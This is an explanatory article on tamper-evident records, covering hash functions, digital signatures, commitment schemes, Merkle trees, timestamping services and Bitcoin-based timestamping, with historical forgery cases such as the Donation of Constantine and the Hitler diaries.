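# Tamper-evident records: commitments, timestamps, append-only logs and replicated archives

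## What it means for a record to be tamper-evident

A record is tamper-evident if a fixed check can detect later changes to it. The record may be a ledger, a file of sensor readings, a contract or an archive of newspapers, and the check may be a short computation or a comparison with copies that other people hold. Most tamper-evident records rely on one or more of four techniques. A commitment is a published value that fixes a statement before its author reveals it. A timestamp ties a document to a date. An append-only log takes new entries but lets readers detect any change to old ones. A replicated archive places copies with so many independent holders that nobody can alter them all. These techniques matter most when the person reading a record has less skill, money or computing power than the person who might have falsified it, and the main question is whether that reader can still trust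 the record.

The record-keeper makes and stores the record, the verifier checks it later, and the forger is anyone who tries to alter, backdate or replace it unnoticed. The forger may be an intruder or the record-keeper, who has the easiest access and often the strongest motive.

People easily confuse "tamper-evident" with "tamper-proof". A tamper-proof object could not be altered at all. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, an encyclopedia entry on computing devices, reports that engineers regard this as only an aspiration, though marketing departments like the word. Engineers speak instead of resisting tampering, detecting it, responding to it and leaving evidence of it. In hardware, evidence means an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. Smith's basic example is a security seal, which an intruder must in theory break but which is often easy to defeat. For data, *Tamper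 resistant*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers processes that make alterations difficult, costly or both. A tamper-evident record, by contrast, need not be difficult to alter. Anyone with access to a computer can change a digit in a file, and the altered file shows no sign of the change, so the evidence has to come from something outside the file.

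### Integrity, authorship, completeness and truth

Suppose a facility has signed an agreement that caps its electricity use. A meter on the supply line takes a reading every hour, and the facility stores the readings. A year later, when there should be 8,760 entries, an outside verifier reads them. One entry gives 412 kilowatt-hours for the hour ending at 3 a.m. on 14 March.

The verifier might want to know four things about that record. Integrity means that the record is the same now as when the facility fixed it. Authorship means that the facility, and nobody else, produced it. Completeness means that it includes everything the facility should have recorded. Truth means that 412 kilowatt-hours really flowed through the line in that hour.

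Any of these can fail while the others hold. If the meter runs slow, the facility may keep a complete, unaltered record that is entirely its own, but the figures will be wrong. If an intruder inserts a figure that happens to be accurate, the record is correct but the facility did not write all of it. If the facility deletes the entries for one bad night, the remaining entries are genuine and correct, but the record is misleading. Completeness also depends on what the verifier has reason to expect. A verifier who knows that every hour needs an entry will notice that six are missing, but will not be able to tell from the record that a second supply cable has no meter.

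In ordinary speech, "authentic" can cover all four. Traditional authentication also combines them. For example, examiners often infer who wrote a document from whether its contents are true.

### Authentication by expert judgement

For most of history, people have settled whether a record was genuine by asking someone who knew the period, the handwriting or the paper. The Donation of Constantine shows how long that can take. It purported to be a decree by the fourth-century emperor giving Pope Sylvester I and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces. The forger wrote it soon after the middle of the eighth century, it spread through a ninth-century collection of church law, and at least ten popes cited it. Almost everyone accepted it until the fifteenth century.

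In 1440 the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla argued in *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* that the document's language showed it was forged. It gave Constantine "satraps", a title Valla thought no Roman of the time would have used. It described the imperial diadem as a crown of pure gold, but Valla objected that a diadem was made of cloth or perhaps silk. It also switched between "we decree" and "we have decreed". Valla added that if popes had governed the West, somebody should be able to name their governors and wars, and collectors should own their coins. Christopher Coleman, who translated the treatise in 1922, points out that Nicholas of Cusa had anticipated some of these arguments about seven years earlier, and that Valla was then secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in dispute with the reigning pope over Italian territory. Exposing the forgery required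 a reader who knew Latin better than the forger did, and it probably helped that Valla's employer wanted it exposed.

Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, was a better imitator. He forged the Hitler diaries, for which the West German magazine *Stern* paid 9.3 million marks, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Stern Presents Hitler's Diaries (April 1983)*. Josef Henke, who was responsible for Nazi party records at the German Federal Archives, described the affair in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*. In 1982 the magazine's journalists showed him a few loose sheets without mentioning diaries. The Archives sent samples, along with genuine Hitler autographs, to the police of Rhineland-Palatinate, who concluded that the writing seemed to be Hitler's. An American and a Swiss examiner agreed. Kujau had also forged some of the comparison samples that the journalists handed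 out, so the examiners' standard was partly his own work.

*Stern* announced its discovery on 22 April 1983, and the Archives then obtained whole volumes. Henke and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, examined them separately so that neither would influence the other. They found that the writer had drawn on the Nazi party newspaper and a postwar edition of Hitler's speeches, copying their mistakes. An August 1937 entry has a general congratulating Hitler on fifty years in the army, when Hitler was 48. In the real telegram, Hitler congratulated the general. Federal laboratories established that the paper, ink and binding did not date from the 1930s or early 1940s, and the Archives announced the forgery on 6 May.

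Experts can detect forgeries. Henke thought the scholarly task was not very difficult and blamed *Stern* for keeping its own historians out. But the verdict depended on which experts *Stern* asked, what it let them see, and which skills Kujau happened to lack. He was good at handwriting but careless about paper and dates. A forger with old paper and a better library would have given Henke much less to work with, and forgers can learn what to avoid from every published exposure.

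### Hash functions

The alternative is a check whose steps leave no room for skill on either side. The usual tool is a hash function, which Barlik and Brain, in *Comparative Analysis of SMT Solvers for Differential Cryptanalysis of SHA-2*, a workshop paper of 2025, define as a deterministic algorithm that maps an input of arbitrary length to an output of fixed size. That output is the digest, and it serves as a fingerprint of the input. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same digest, on any machine and for any user. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies several such functions. The one most often met is SHA-256, whose digest is 256 bits long, or 64 characters in hexadecimal notation (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). Here are the SHA-256 digests of a five-letter word with a small and a capital initial:

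```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

The two inputs differ by a single bit in the standard encoding of text. Their digests agree in three of the 64 positions, while two random strings would agree in about four.

The algorithm first pads the message and cuts it into 512-bit blocks. It starts from eight fixed 32-bit numbers derived from the square roots of the first eight primes. It mixes each block into those numbers in 64 rounds of additions, rotations and bitwise operations, and the result becomes the starting point for the next block. After the last block, the eight numbers joined together are the digest. A changed digit near the top of a long file therefore alters every step after it.

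Each midnight, the facility can compute the digest of that day's file of 24 readings and send the digest to the verifier. A year later it hands over the 365 files, and the verifier recomputes each digest and compares it with the one received at the time. If someone has since changed 412 to 312 in the file for 14 March, the two digests for that day will not match. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of ink or writing style, so a second verifier with the same files and digests gets the same result. A year of digests takes up less than 12 kilobytes.

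A mismatch does not show which digit changed, who changed it or why, and a file that someone has saved again in another format fails the check just as a falsified one does. The verifier must also have received the digest independently of whoever might alter the file. If the facility stored each digest beside its file, a forger could change the file and replace the digest with one that matches. The verifier would then be comparing one forgery with another, as the handwriting examiners did when they compared Kujau's forged diaries with samples he had also forged.

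There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible digests and vastly more possible files, so different files with the same digest must exist. The safety of the method rests on nobody being able to find them. Cryptographers distinguish three tasks that a good hash function *H* should make infeasible:

- Preimage resistance: given only a digest *y*, an attacker cannot find an input *x* with *H*(*x*) = *y*.
- Second-preimage resistance: given an input *x*, an attacker cannot find a different input *x′* with *H*(*x′*) = *H*(*x*).
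- Collision resistance: an attacker who may choose both inputs freely cannot find any two different ones with *H*(*x*) = *H*(*x′*).

An intruder who wants to replace the file for 14 March after the verifier has its digest needs a second preimage, because the original file is already fixed. The facility needs only a collision, because it writes the file before it sends the digest. It could prepare two files with the same digest, one with the true readings and one with lower ones, and later produce whichever suits it. Anyone who can find second preimages can also find collisions, by picking any input and finding a second preimage for it, so collision resistance is the stronger requirement. It is also the one that matters when the record-keeper may be the forger. Preimage resistance has more to do with secrecy, since it stops a reader of the digest from recovering the file.

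NIST calls its hash functions secure because finding a preimage or a collision is computationally infeasible. This is well supported but unproven; the best published collision attack on SHA-256 that Barlik and Brain list covers 31 of the 64 rounds. The claim also applies only to the whole digest. OpenWRT, an operating system for routers, once relied on just 12 characters of a SHA-256 digest, and a researcher found a collision on them by brute force.

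### Digital signatures

Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest does not show who produced a file. Cryptographers use digital signatures for that purpose. The signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. A signing algorithm computes the signature from the private key and the message's digest. A second algorithm takes the message, the signature and the public key and returns "valid" or "invalid". Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, though this too rests on an unproven assumption. Changing the message changes its digest, so the old signature fails on the new message. A valid signature therefore establishes that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not establish that the key belongs to the facility or that the signer had not stolen it. The facility can also sign the figure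 412 in March and the figure 312 a year later, and both signatures will be valid. To detect that a record-keeper has rewritten its own records, the verifier needs a digest or a copy made at the time of the original.

### The central argument

The case for trusting a record of this kind has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The record-keeper fixed the record at a known time, for instance by sending its digest to the verifier.
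2. Changing the record unnoticed after that time would take an infeasible computation, or the alteration of many independent copies.
3. The verifier can run the check reliably.
4. Therefore the verifier can know that the record has not changed since that time, without matching the forger's intelligence.

A clever forger can still try to break the mathematics, gain access to the copies or corrupt the verifier's own equipment, but a more skilful imitation no longer helps. Kujau's chances of going undetected improved with every detail he got right, whereas a falsified meter file fails the check however plausible its readings are.

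The verifier still relies on experts, since few people could judge SHA-256 for themselves, but these experts differ from those in *Stern* in when and how they work. Cryptanalysts attack a hash function in public for years before a given record depends on it, and their results apply to every record that uses it. The handwriting examiners in *Stern* had to judge one object from samples that an interested party had selected. Relying on cryptanalysts remains a weakness in one case, where somebody discovers a shortcut and keeps it secret.

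Expert judgement can also be applied to records that had no fixed check set up in advance. Valla could examine a charter almost seven centuries old even though nobody had lodged a digest of it. A digest made in 1440 would have shown only what the text was in 1440. A fixed check has to be in place before anyone has a reason to doubt the record. If the record-keeper never sets one up, the verifier has to rely on expert judgement, as Valla did.

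The premises do not establish that a record is true or complete, and a stronger hash function would not change that. If *Stern* had computed a digest of each volume on the day it arrived, every later check would have succeeded, because nobody altered the diaries after Kujau forged them. In the meter example, a verifier can detect some omissions, because they expect a digest every midnight and will notice if one does not arrive. That protection comes from the agreed schedule and extends only to what the schedule covers.

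## Committing to a statement before revealing it

Unlike the facility in the meter example, many record-keepers do not want a verifier to read their files, at least for a while. Hourly electricity readings can show a competitor when a production line is running, and a mathematician with a new proof may want to establish priority before rivals see the argument. Such people need to fix a statement now and keep it secret until later. They can do this with a cryptographic commitment scheme, which Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares to a locked, opaque box. The committer puts a message in the box, hands the box over, and supplies the key later.

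### Commit and reveal

A commitment scheme works in two stages, which may be minutes or years apart.

1. To commit, the committer takes a message *m*, draws a random value *r*, computes *c* = Commit(*m*; *r*) and sends *c* to the verifier. The committer keeps *m* and *r* private.
2. To reveal, or "open", the committer sends *m* and *r*. The verifier recomputes Commit(*m*; *r*) and accepts *m* only if the result equals *c*.

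Rotem's example is a coin toss between two students, Alice and Bob, who sit on different floors and can't agree where to have lunch. If Alice tosses a coin and messages the result, Bob has no reason to believe her. Instead, Alice picks a random bit and sends Bob a commitment to it, Bob replies with a random bit of his own, and Alice opens her commitment. They go to one café if the bits match and the other if they differ. Bob has to choose before he knows Alice's bit, and Alice can't change hers after she sees his. However, Alice learns the result first, and the commitment can't force her to reveal her bit. If she dislikes the result, she can refuse to open the commitment, which leaves Bob without a valid result.

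Rotem defines the two properties the students rely on as games that an attacker should almost never win:

- Hiding: the attacker names two messages. The committer picks one of them by a fair coin toss and sends a commitment to it. The attacker must tell which message it contains. Guessing succeeds half the time, and the scheme is hiding if no feasible attacker does better than that by more than a negligible amount.
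- Binding: the attacker must produce one commitment *c* and two openings, (*m*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>0</sub>) and (*m*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>), with different messages that both pass the check. The scheme is binding if every feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of doing so.

A probability is negligible if, for every fixed *k*, it eventually falls below 1/λ<sup>*k*</sup> as the security parameter λ grows. This parameter is often the length of the random value in bits. For example, a probability of 1 in 2<sup>λ</sup> is negligible. Computational hiding and binding only have to hold against attackers with limited computing power. Either property is statistical if even an attacker with unlimited computing power has only a negligible advantage, and perfect if that attacker has no advantage.

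### Why a bare digest hides nothing

The simplest commitment is the digest of the message, but it does not hide the message if an attacker can list the possibilities. If the meter reports whole kilowatt-hours and the supply line cannot carry more than 2,000 in an hour, there are 2,001 possible readings. A verifier who receives the SHA-256 digest of "412" can hash 0, 1, 2 and so on, and will find the match on the 413th try, which takes a laptop a few milliseconds. This does not break SHA-256, because preimage resistance protects only inputs that an attacker cannot list. The same attack defeats any commitment computed without randomness. In the hiding game, the attacker names 411 and 412, computes both commitments and compares them with the one received.

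The committer can fix this by hashing a long random value *r* together with the reading *m*, so that *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*). If *r* has 256 random bits, the verifier would have to guess it as well as the reading. Rotem shows that when *r* and the digest are both λ bits long, an attacker who can evaluate *H* *q* times wins the hiding game with probability at most 1/2 + *q*/(2<sup>λ</sup> − *q*) and breaks binding with probability at most (*q*² + 1)/2<sup>λ</sup>. For λ = 256 and 2<sup>80</sup> evaluations, the advantage against hiding is about 2<sup>−176</sup> and the chance of breaking binding is about 2<sup>−96</sup>. Binding is weaker because a dishonest committer can use a match between any two of the *q* results.

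These bounds treat *H* as a function picked at random from all possible functions, an idealisation called the random oracle model. SHA-256 is a fixed algorithm, so applying the bounds to it is heuristic. Rotem notes that researchers have built contrived schemes that are secure in the model and insecure with every real hash function, but that nobody has broken a natural scheme in this way. Zhandry and Zhang (2021), in *Notes for Lecture 10*, point out that collision resistance alone is not enough for hiding. If a collision-resistant function is changed to also output the first bit of its input before the digest, collisions are as hard to find as before, but every commitment leaks a bit of the message.

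The random value needs a fixed length. Otherwise, the facility could move the boundary between the reading and the random value, and open a commitment to 412 as a reading of 41 followed by a random value that starts with 2. The facility must also keep every random value safe. If it loses one, it can't open that commitment, and the verifier can't tell an honest loss from a refusal.

### Why no scheme is perfect on both sides

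Two toy schemes show the difficulty of binding the facility to a reading while keeping it hidden. In the first, the facility publishes the reading itself, which is perfectly binding but doesn't hide the reading. In the second, it adds a secret random number between 0 and 2,000 to the reading, subtracts 2,001 if the sum exceeds 2,000, and publishes the result. A published value of 1,000 could be a reading of 412 with the random number 588, or a reading of 312 with 688. Every possible reading is equally compatible with the published value, so the verifier learns nothing about the reading, but the facility can later claim any reading.

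No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If a scheme is perfectly hiding, each possible value of *c* must be equally likely whether the message is 412 or 312, since otherwise an attacker with unlimited time could use the difference to win the hiding game more than half the time. Now suppose the facility commits to 412 and gets a particular *c*. That value can also occur for 312, so some random value *r′* satisfies Commit(312; *r′*) = *c*. The facility can therefore open *c* as 312, and the scheme is not perfectly binding. Finding *r′* may take an infeasible amount of computation, but perfect binding has to hold even against a committer who can do it. Conversely, if each *c* has only one possible message, a verifier with unlimited computing power can find it by trying every message with every random value until *c* appears.

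Canetti and Haitner (2011) set this proof as an exercise in *Problem Set 4*, with a bonus for extending it to schemes that are both statistically hiding and statistically binding. Quantum communication doesn't help either, according to lecture notes from the University of Waterloo.

A scheme's designer must therefore choose whose computing power to make assumptions about. Pedersen commitments, which Rotem also describes, are perfectly hiding. They work in a cyclic group, a set of elements that are all powers of one element *g*. The setup picks another element *h* at random. To commit to a number *x*, the committer picks a random number *r* and computes *c* = *g*<sup>*r*</sup>*h*<sup>*x*</sup>. Because *r* is random, *c* is equally likely to be any element, whatever *x* is. Binding depends on the committer not knowing the exponent *a* for which *h* = *g*<sup>*a*</sup>. A committer who knew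 it could open *c* as any other number *x′* by presenting *r* + *a*(*x* − *x′*) as the random number. Finding *a* from *g* and *h* is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve in suitable groups.

Other schemes are perfectly binding, but their secrecy depends on an assumption. The choice matters for records that people will consult decades later. If somebody learns to compute discrete logarithms, the contents of an unopened Pedersen commitment stay secret, but its owner can open it to any message. A similar breakthrough against a perfectly binding scheme would expose the message, but the owner still couldn't change it. A verifier who expects the record-keeper to have far more computing power should prefer binding that needs no assumption. Zhandry and Zhang make the same choice for the proof systems they build from commitments, because they want false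 statements to be rejected even when the prover has unlimited computing power.

### What a short digest costs

Perfect binding also requires longer commitments. If each commitment can open to only one message, there must be at least as many possible commitments as possible messages. With 2,001 possible values an hour, a day of 24 readings has 2,001<sup>24</sup> possible outcomes, or about 2<sup>263</sup>. SHA-256 has only 2<sup>256</sup> digests, so on average about 147 possible days share each digest. A week of 168 readings has about 2<sup>1842</sup> possible outcomes, so a perfectly binding commitment would need at least 231 bytes, compared with 32 for the digest.

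A digest shorter than the message binds only as long as collisions stay infeasible to find. Cryptographers call this kind of unproven belief a hardness assumption, and the record-keeper accepts it to save space. A day's readings, packed as tightly as possible, fill 33 bytes, so a 32-byte digest saves only one byte. A video archive of many gigabytes also has a 32-byte digest, so the saving is far larger.

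Publishing the full text of a statement is perfectly binding but hides nothing. It needs no assumption about computation, since the verifier compares one text with another. Publishing an encrypted text and releasing the key later keeps the statement secret until then. For *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg, Hairer and colleagues set ten research questions in mathematics as a test for AI systems and uploaded encrypted proofs of the answers. The United Nations University reports that they scheduled the key for release on 13 February 2026, which gave solvers a week.

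Encrypting a statement does not automatically bind its author to it, though. The toy scheme that adds a random number to the reading is an encryption scheme whose key is the random number, and the author can later choose a key that decrypts the published value to any message. Publishing a digest of the key as well prevents this, but the commitment then relies on the hash function again.

### Merkle trees

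The facility might want to commit to a whole week of readings and later open only one of them. If it sends one digest of the whole file, it must reveal the whole file to open any reading. If it sends 168 separate commitments, the verifier has to keep 5,376 bytes. With a Merkle tree, the verifier keeps only one 32-byte digest for the week, and the facility can still open a single reading.

The facility first commits to each reading *m* by computing *H*(*m*, *r*), with a fresh random value *r* each time. These 168 digests are the leaves. It then joins neighbouring leaves in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the step on the results until one digest remains. When a row has an odd number of digests, the last one moves up unchanged. The rows shrink from 168 to 84, 42, 21, 11, 6, 3, 2 and finally 1. The facility sends this final digest, called the root, to the verifier.

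Suppose the week began at midnight on 10 March. The reading for the hour ending at 3 a.m. on 14 March is then number 99. To open it, the facility sends the reading, its random value and the eight digests that the verifier needs to climb from leaf 99 to the root:

| Step | Readings under the digest supplied | Readings under the verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99–100 |
| 2 | 97–98 | 97–100 |
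| 3 | 101–104 | 97–104 |
| 4 | 105–112 | 97–112 |
| 5 | 113–128 | 97–128 |
| 6 | 65–96 | 65–128 |
| 7 | 1–64 | 1–128 |
| 8 | 129–168 | 1–168 |

At each step the verifier joins the supplied digest to its own result, in the order of the readings, and hashes the pair. If the last result equals the root, the reading was number 99 in the week the facility committed to. The eight digests, called an inclusion proof, take 256 bytes. Because some digests moved up without a partner, readings 129 to 160 need only seven digests and readings 161 to 168 need only five.

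Each doubling of the number of readings adds one digest to the longest proof, so for *n* readings it has log<sub>2</sub> *n* digests, rounded up. A proof needs at most 14 digests for a year of 8,760 readings and at most 30 for a billion readings.

If the facility later tried to prove that reading 99 was 312, its false proof would have to end at the same root as the true one. Comparing the two proofs from the root back, the verifier would find two different inputs with the same digest, which is a collision. The tree is therefore as binding as its hash function is collision-resistant, provided that the verifier knows how many leaves the tree has and that the facility hashes leaves and pairs in distinguishable formats. If the formats were the same, somebody could pass off a joined pair of digests as a reading.

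The random values matter here too, because opening reading 99 gives the verifier the leaf for reading 100. If that leaf were a digest of the reading alone, the verifier could find the reading by trying all 2,001 possible values. With a random value in each leaf, the other 167 readings remain secret. A state under an arms treaty could use the same method to commit to a list of all its sites and open only the entry that inspectors ask about.

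### Committing to every outcome

Binding applies to each commitment separately and doesn't limit how many a person can make. A forecaster who wants to appear to have predicted the winners of ten tennis matches can publish 1,024 commitments, one for each possible set of results, and later open only the correct one, which will pass every check. Because the scheme hides the contents of unopened commitments, the audience can't tell whether the other 1,023 are also forecasts. A forecaster who can find hash collisions, as anyone now can for the old hash function MD5, needs to publish only one digest that matches all 1,024 forecasts.

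The remedy is a rule that each forecaster registers one digest in one slot of a public list before the first match, and the audience ignores everything outside the list. The forecaster's chance of getting all ten matches right by luck is then 1 in 1,024. An unopened slot has to count as a wrong forecast, or forecasters could reveal only when it suits them, as Alice could. The list also has to tie each slot to a real person, because someone registering under 1,024 names could commit to every possible outcome.

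The Ramanujan Machine (2026), a research group at the Technion in Haifa, ran a mathematics contest in July 2026 with a similar public list but without the one-slot rule. Entrants had until 23:59 UTC on 1 August to prove formulas for constants such as π. The contest had ten problems, and the organisers at first kept their own proofs of eight encrypted (*The Ramanujan Challenge for AI*, 2026). The contest page has 163 rows, each with an entrant's name, a SHA-256 digest and a time. One name appears in 26 rows. Some entrants gave only initials, one is listed as "11", and the last row is timed almost two minutes into 2 August.

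The contest rules set no limit on entries. They do not mention the digests, so it is unclear exactly which files each digest covers. The entrants gave their solutions to the organisers, so the digests kept the solutions secret only from the public. The digests were probably computed from the files alone. Two of them appear twice under the same name, four and eight days apart, so any reader can tell that the entrant sent identical material again. Adding a fresh random value to the files before computing each digest would have concealed this.

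The list could still settle a dispute over credit. The organisers promised to credit proofs of the two open conjectures in order of submission. If readers trust the organisers' clock, an entrant can show what they had sent by the listed time by publishing the exact file that their row refers to.

Multiple entries also do less harm in this contest than in forecasting, because a proof has to be correct whatever else its author sent. They can still distort statistics. The analysis in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out 39 of the 228 submissions received through the page and by email, because the same entrants had replaced them with later versions. Of the 137 remaining entries on the eight questions with known proofs, 54 had a correct written proof and 53 had major problems. The digests commit entrants to the bad proofs as well as the good ones. Sorani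 and colleagues anonymised and shuffled the results so that nobody could match a verdict to a digest on the public list.

A single slot is impractical for a committer with good reason to make thousands of commitments, who can instead keep the unopened ones publicly visible. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude AI models, uses them to look for security flaws in open-source software. It wants to be able to show later what it found without revealing unfixed flaws to attackers. Its public ledger held 7,349 commitments on 2 November 2026, each a SHA-3-512 digest of the details of one finding. Only the digest and a date are public until Anthropic has notified the software's maintainers. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

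If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the digest and date stay on the ledger with a note of the withdrawal, and according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a digest. Readers can therefore count failures and unopened entries as well as successes, but they need an earlier copy of the ledger to check that nothing has been removed. They also need the full digests, because the 12 characters shown for each entry on the main page are too few to bind anyone to a particular statement. The dates are weaker evidence than the digests because Anthropic takes them from its own records and states that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the digest or first listed it.

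## Proving when a record existed

A digest fixes a record's contents but doesn't show when the record existed. Anyone can hash a file today and claim to have done so in 2019. To date a record, its owner has to link it to events whose dates are already known.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes how to show that a document is older or newer than a certain moment. To show that it is older, its owner causes a publicly observable event that depends on the document, such as publishing its digest in a newspaper. To show that it is newer, the owner includes something in it that nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. Record-keepers mostly need to show that a record is older, because forgers usually want a record to look older than it is.

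### Stamping services and their accomplices

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from a naive design called a digital safety-deposit box. A client sends a document to a stamping service, which records the date and keeps a copy. The service can then read the document, and long documents take a lot of bandwidth and storage. The service may also lose or corrupt its copy, or help a client lie about the date.

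To timestamp a record, a client sends only its digest to a service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The client can check the result at once, and the service doesn't have to keep anything. But a service that colludes with a client can still sign any digest with any date.

To prevent that, Haber and Stornetta linked each certificate to the one before it. Suppose the facility's digest for 14 March is request number 5,000. Its certificate contains the number, the time, the facility's identity and the digest. It also contains the time, client and digest of request 4,999, and a digest of the linking data in certificate 4,999. Each certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones, forming a hash chain. When request 5,001 arrives, the service tells the facility who sent it.

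Anyone who doubts the date can ask that client for certificate 5,001, which should contain the facility's digest. They can keep checking in either direction, from 5,002 onward or from 4,999 back. This defeats a conspiracy between the facility and the service to falsify the date. To backdate a file, the two would have to fit its digest into certificates that other clients already hold, which requires a hash collision. To postdate one, they would have to include digests that other clients haven't sent yet. Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on distributed computing, points out that the protection against postdating assumes the service can't predict or control future requests.

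The conspirators can still invent a chain of clients long enough that the challenger gives up before reaching a real one. The scheme also needs clients to keep their certificates for years. In a variant, the service links each certificate to the previous *k* certificates, so a challenger can go to any of the next *k* clients and doesn't depend on a single client having kept its files. Neither version can date a request more precisely than the interval between the requests just before and after it.

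Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The client feeds the document's digest into a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short input into unpredictable output, and uses the output to select *k* other users from a public directory. Each of them signs the digest and the current time, and the *k* signatures together are the timestamp. To get a false date, a client needs a digest that selects only users willing to lie. If a fraction ε of the users would lie, finding one takes about ε<sup>−*k*</sup> attempts. Requiring 24 signatures therefore forces the client to make about 10<sup>24</sup> attempts when a tenth of the users would lie. If nine tenths would, the same protection requires 525 signatures.

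Random signers defeat even a very large conspiracy, as long as the fraction of corrupt users never exceeds what the designers allowed for. That condition is hard to meet for old records, because a forger who eventually steals most users' private keys can sign records with any past date. Linking resists this attack better because, as Haber and Stornetta note, the order in the chain does not depend on signatures.

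### A digest in the newspaper

Calling strangers to compare certificates is laborious, so Bayer and colleagues proposed that the service combine all the digests from a period into a Merkle tree and publish the root, for example in a newspaper advertisement that libraries keep on microfilm. Scientists from Bellcore, the research company where Haber and Stornetta worked, founded Surety in 1994 to sell timestamping. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, customers send digests, Surety hashes them into a running chain of summary values, and once a week it prints the latest value in *The New York Times*. Each customer receives a certificate called a seal. Anyone who has the file, the seal and the right issue of the newspaper can verify the timestamp without Surety's help.

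Suppose a forger wants to pass off a new contract as one from March 1999. The forger could try to connect the contract to the value printed that week, but that value is already fixed, so this takes a second preimage. The alternative is to change the printed value in the copies that libraries around the world hold. A verifier could still detect the change by comparing the altered value with later issues, because each weekly value depends on all the earlier ones. By 2018, the forger would have had to alter about a thousand issues to hide it.

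The newspaper dates a file only to the week, so the hour depends on Surety's own clock. Until the paper goes to press, Surety could rebuild the current week's chain, and the only evidence of this would be the seals that customers already hold. The printed value also helps only people who look at it. Letters Blogatory, a legal blog, notes that a verifier has to go to the library and not simply rely on the website.

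### Signed timestamps and leaked keys

The internet's standard timestamping method relies on a trusted authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, defines it. The authority receives a digest of the file, not the file itself, and returns a token containing the digest, the time, a serial number and the policy under which the authority operates. It signs the token with a key used only for that purpose. A client without a reliable clock can include a large random number in its request, which the authority copies into the token so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

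Time-stamping by a trusted authority is quick and precise. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. But the verifier has to trust the authority to be honest and to protect its signing key.

If a thief copies that key several years from now, they could make a token for a meter file that shows 312 instead of 412 and date it 14 March. No verifier could tell it from a genuine one by examining the token alone. Genuine tokens from before the theft would also stop being reliable evidence, because the thief could have made them. Adams and colleagues therefore advise against trusting any token signed with a leaked key. But if the authority retires a key that has not leaked and states the reason, tokens already signed with that key stay valid.

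Adams and colleagues suggest two safeguards against forged tokens. The authority can keep a record of every token it issues, so that a forged token would be missing from the record, or the client can get tokens from two authorities, so that a thief would need both keys. The record helps only if the authority can show that nobody has added entries after the fact. One way to show this is to link the entries in a hash chain and publish the chain's values.

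### Bitcoin and proof of work

Bitcoin, a digital currency that started in 2009, replaces both the trusted stamper and the newspaper with a competition among computers, called miners, to add the next block to a ledger. The ledger is a hash chain of blocks, each of which holds a batch of transactions. A block's 80-byte header includes the digest of the previous header, the root of a Merkle tree of the transactions, the time, and a number that miners can set freely. Miners change this number and rehash the header until the digest, read as a number, falls below a target. No known method is much better than trial and error, so a valid header shows that somebody did a great deal of hashing. This is called proof of work. The winner receives new bitcoins and fees. The software regularly adjusts the target so that a block appears about every ten minutes. If two versions of the chain exist, users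 accept the one that contains more work.

Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, announced OpenTimestamps in 2016 to let people date files using Bitcoin's ledger. The user's computer hashes the file and sends a digest to a public server. Every second the server joins the digests it has received into a Merkle tree, and a second server, called a calendar, later puts many such trees into a single Bitcoin transaction. The finished proof is a list of instructions for repeatedly adding certain bytes and hashing the result. A verifier who follows them from the file's digest should arrive at the root in a particular block header. If so, the file is older than the block, because a different file would have led to a different header. The servers can go offline or lose a proof, but they can't forge one. Todd's demonstration file, which contains the words "Hello World!", leads to a block from 28 May 2015.

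A forger who wants to slip a digest into yesterday's blocks has to redo the work in them and in every block since. That takes no flaw in SHA-256, only machines and electricity. On 27 November 2026 the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). A block takes on average 2<sup>32</sup> times that many attempts, and there are 144 blocks in a day, so a day's work is about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> attempts. Three other figures help to put a price on it:

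- Hashrate Index (2025) groups mining operations by efficiency, and its middle group uses 19 to 25 joules per trillion attempts.
- The average miner spends about $62,000 on electricity per bitcoin, by an estimate that *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report, takes from the news site The Block.
- Miners receive 3.125 new bitcoins per block, as Yellow's *Bitcoin hashrate drops below 1 zettahash for first time since September 2025* notes, or 450 a day.

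| To redo one day of blocks | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Hash attempts | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Electricity, at 20 joules per trillion attempts | 500 gigawatt-hours |
| Electricity bill, at $62,000 per bitcoin | $28 million |
| Three-kilowatt machines needed to finish in a day | 6.9 million |

These figures are a minimum, because the other miners keep extending the genuine chain. A forger with twice their computing power would catch up from one day behind in one day, after doing two days' work. That would take $56 million of electricity and about 14 million machines, which would cost $14 billion even at $1,000 each. A forger who took over 51 per cent of the existing machines would avoid that purchase but gain only a fiftieth of a day's work each day, and so would need 50 days to replace one day of blocks and 50 years to replace one year. The forger might recover some of the cost as mining rewards,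 but Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps has timestamped entire Internet Archive* predicts that many users would notice such a rewrite and might act to block it.

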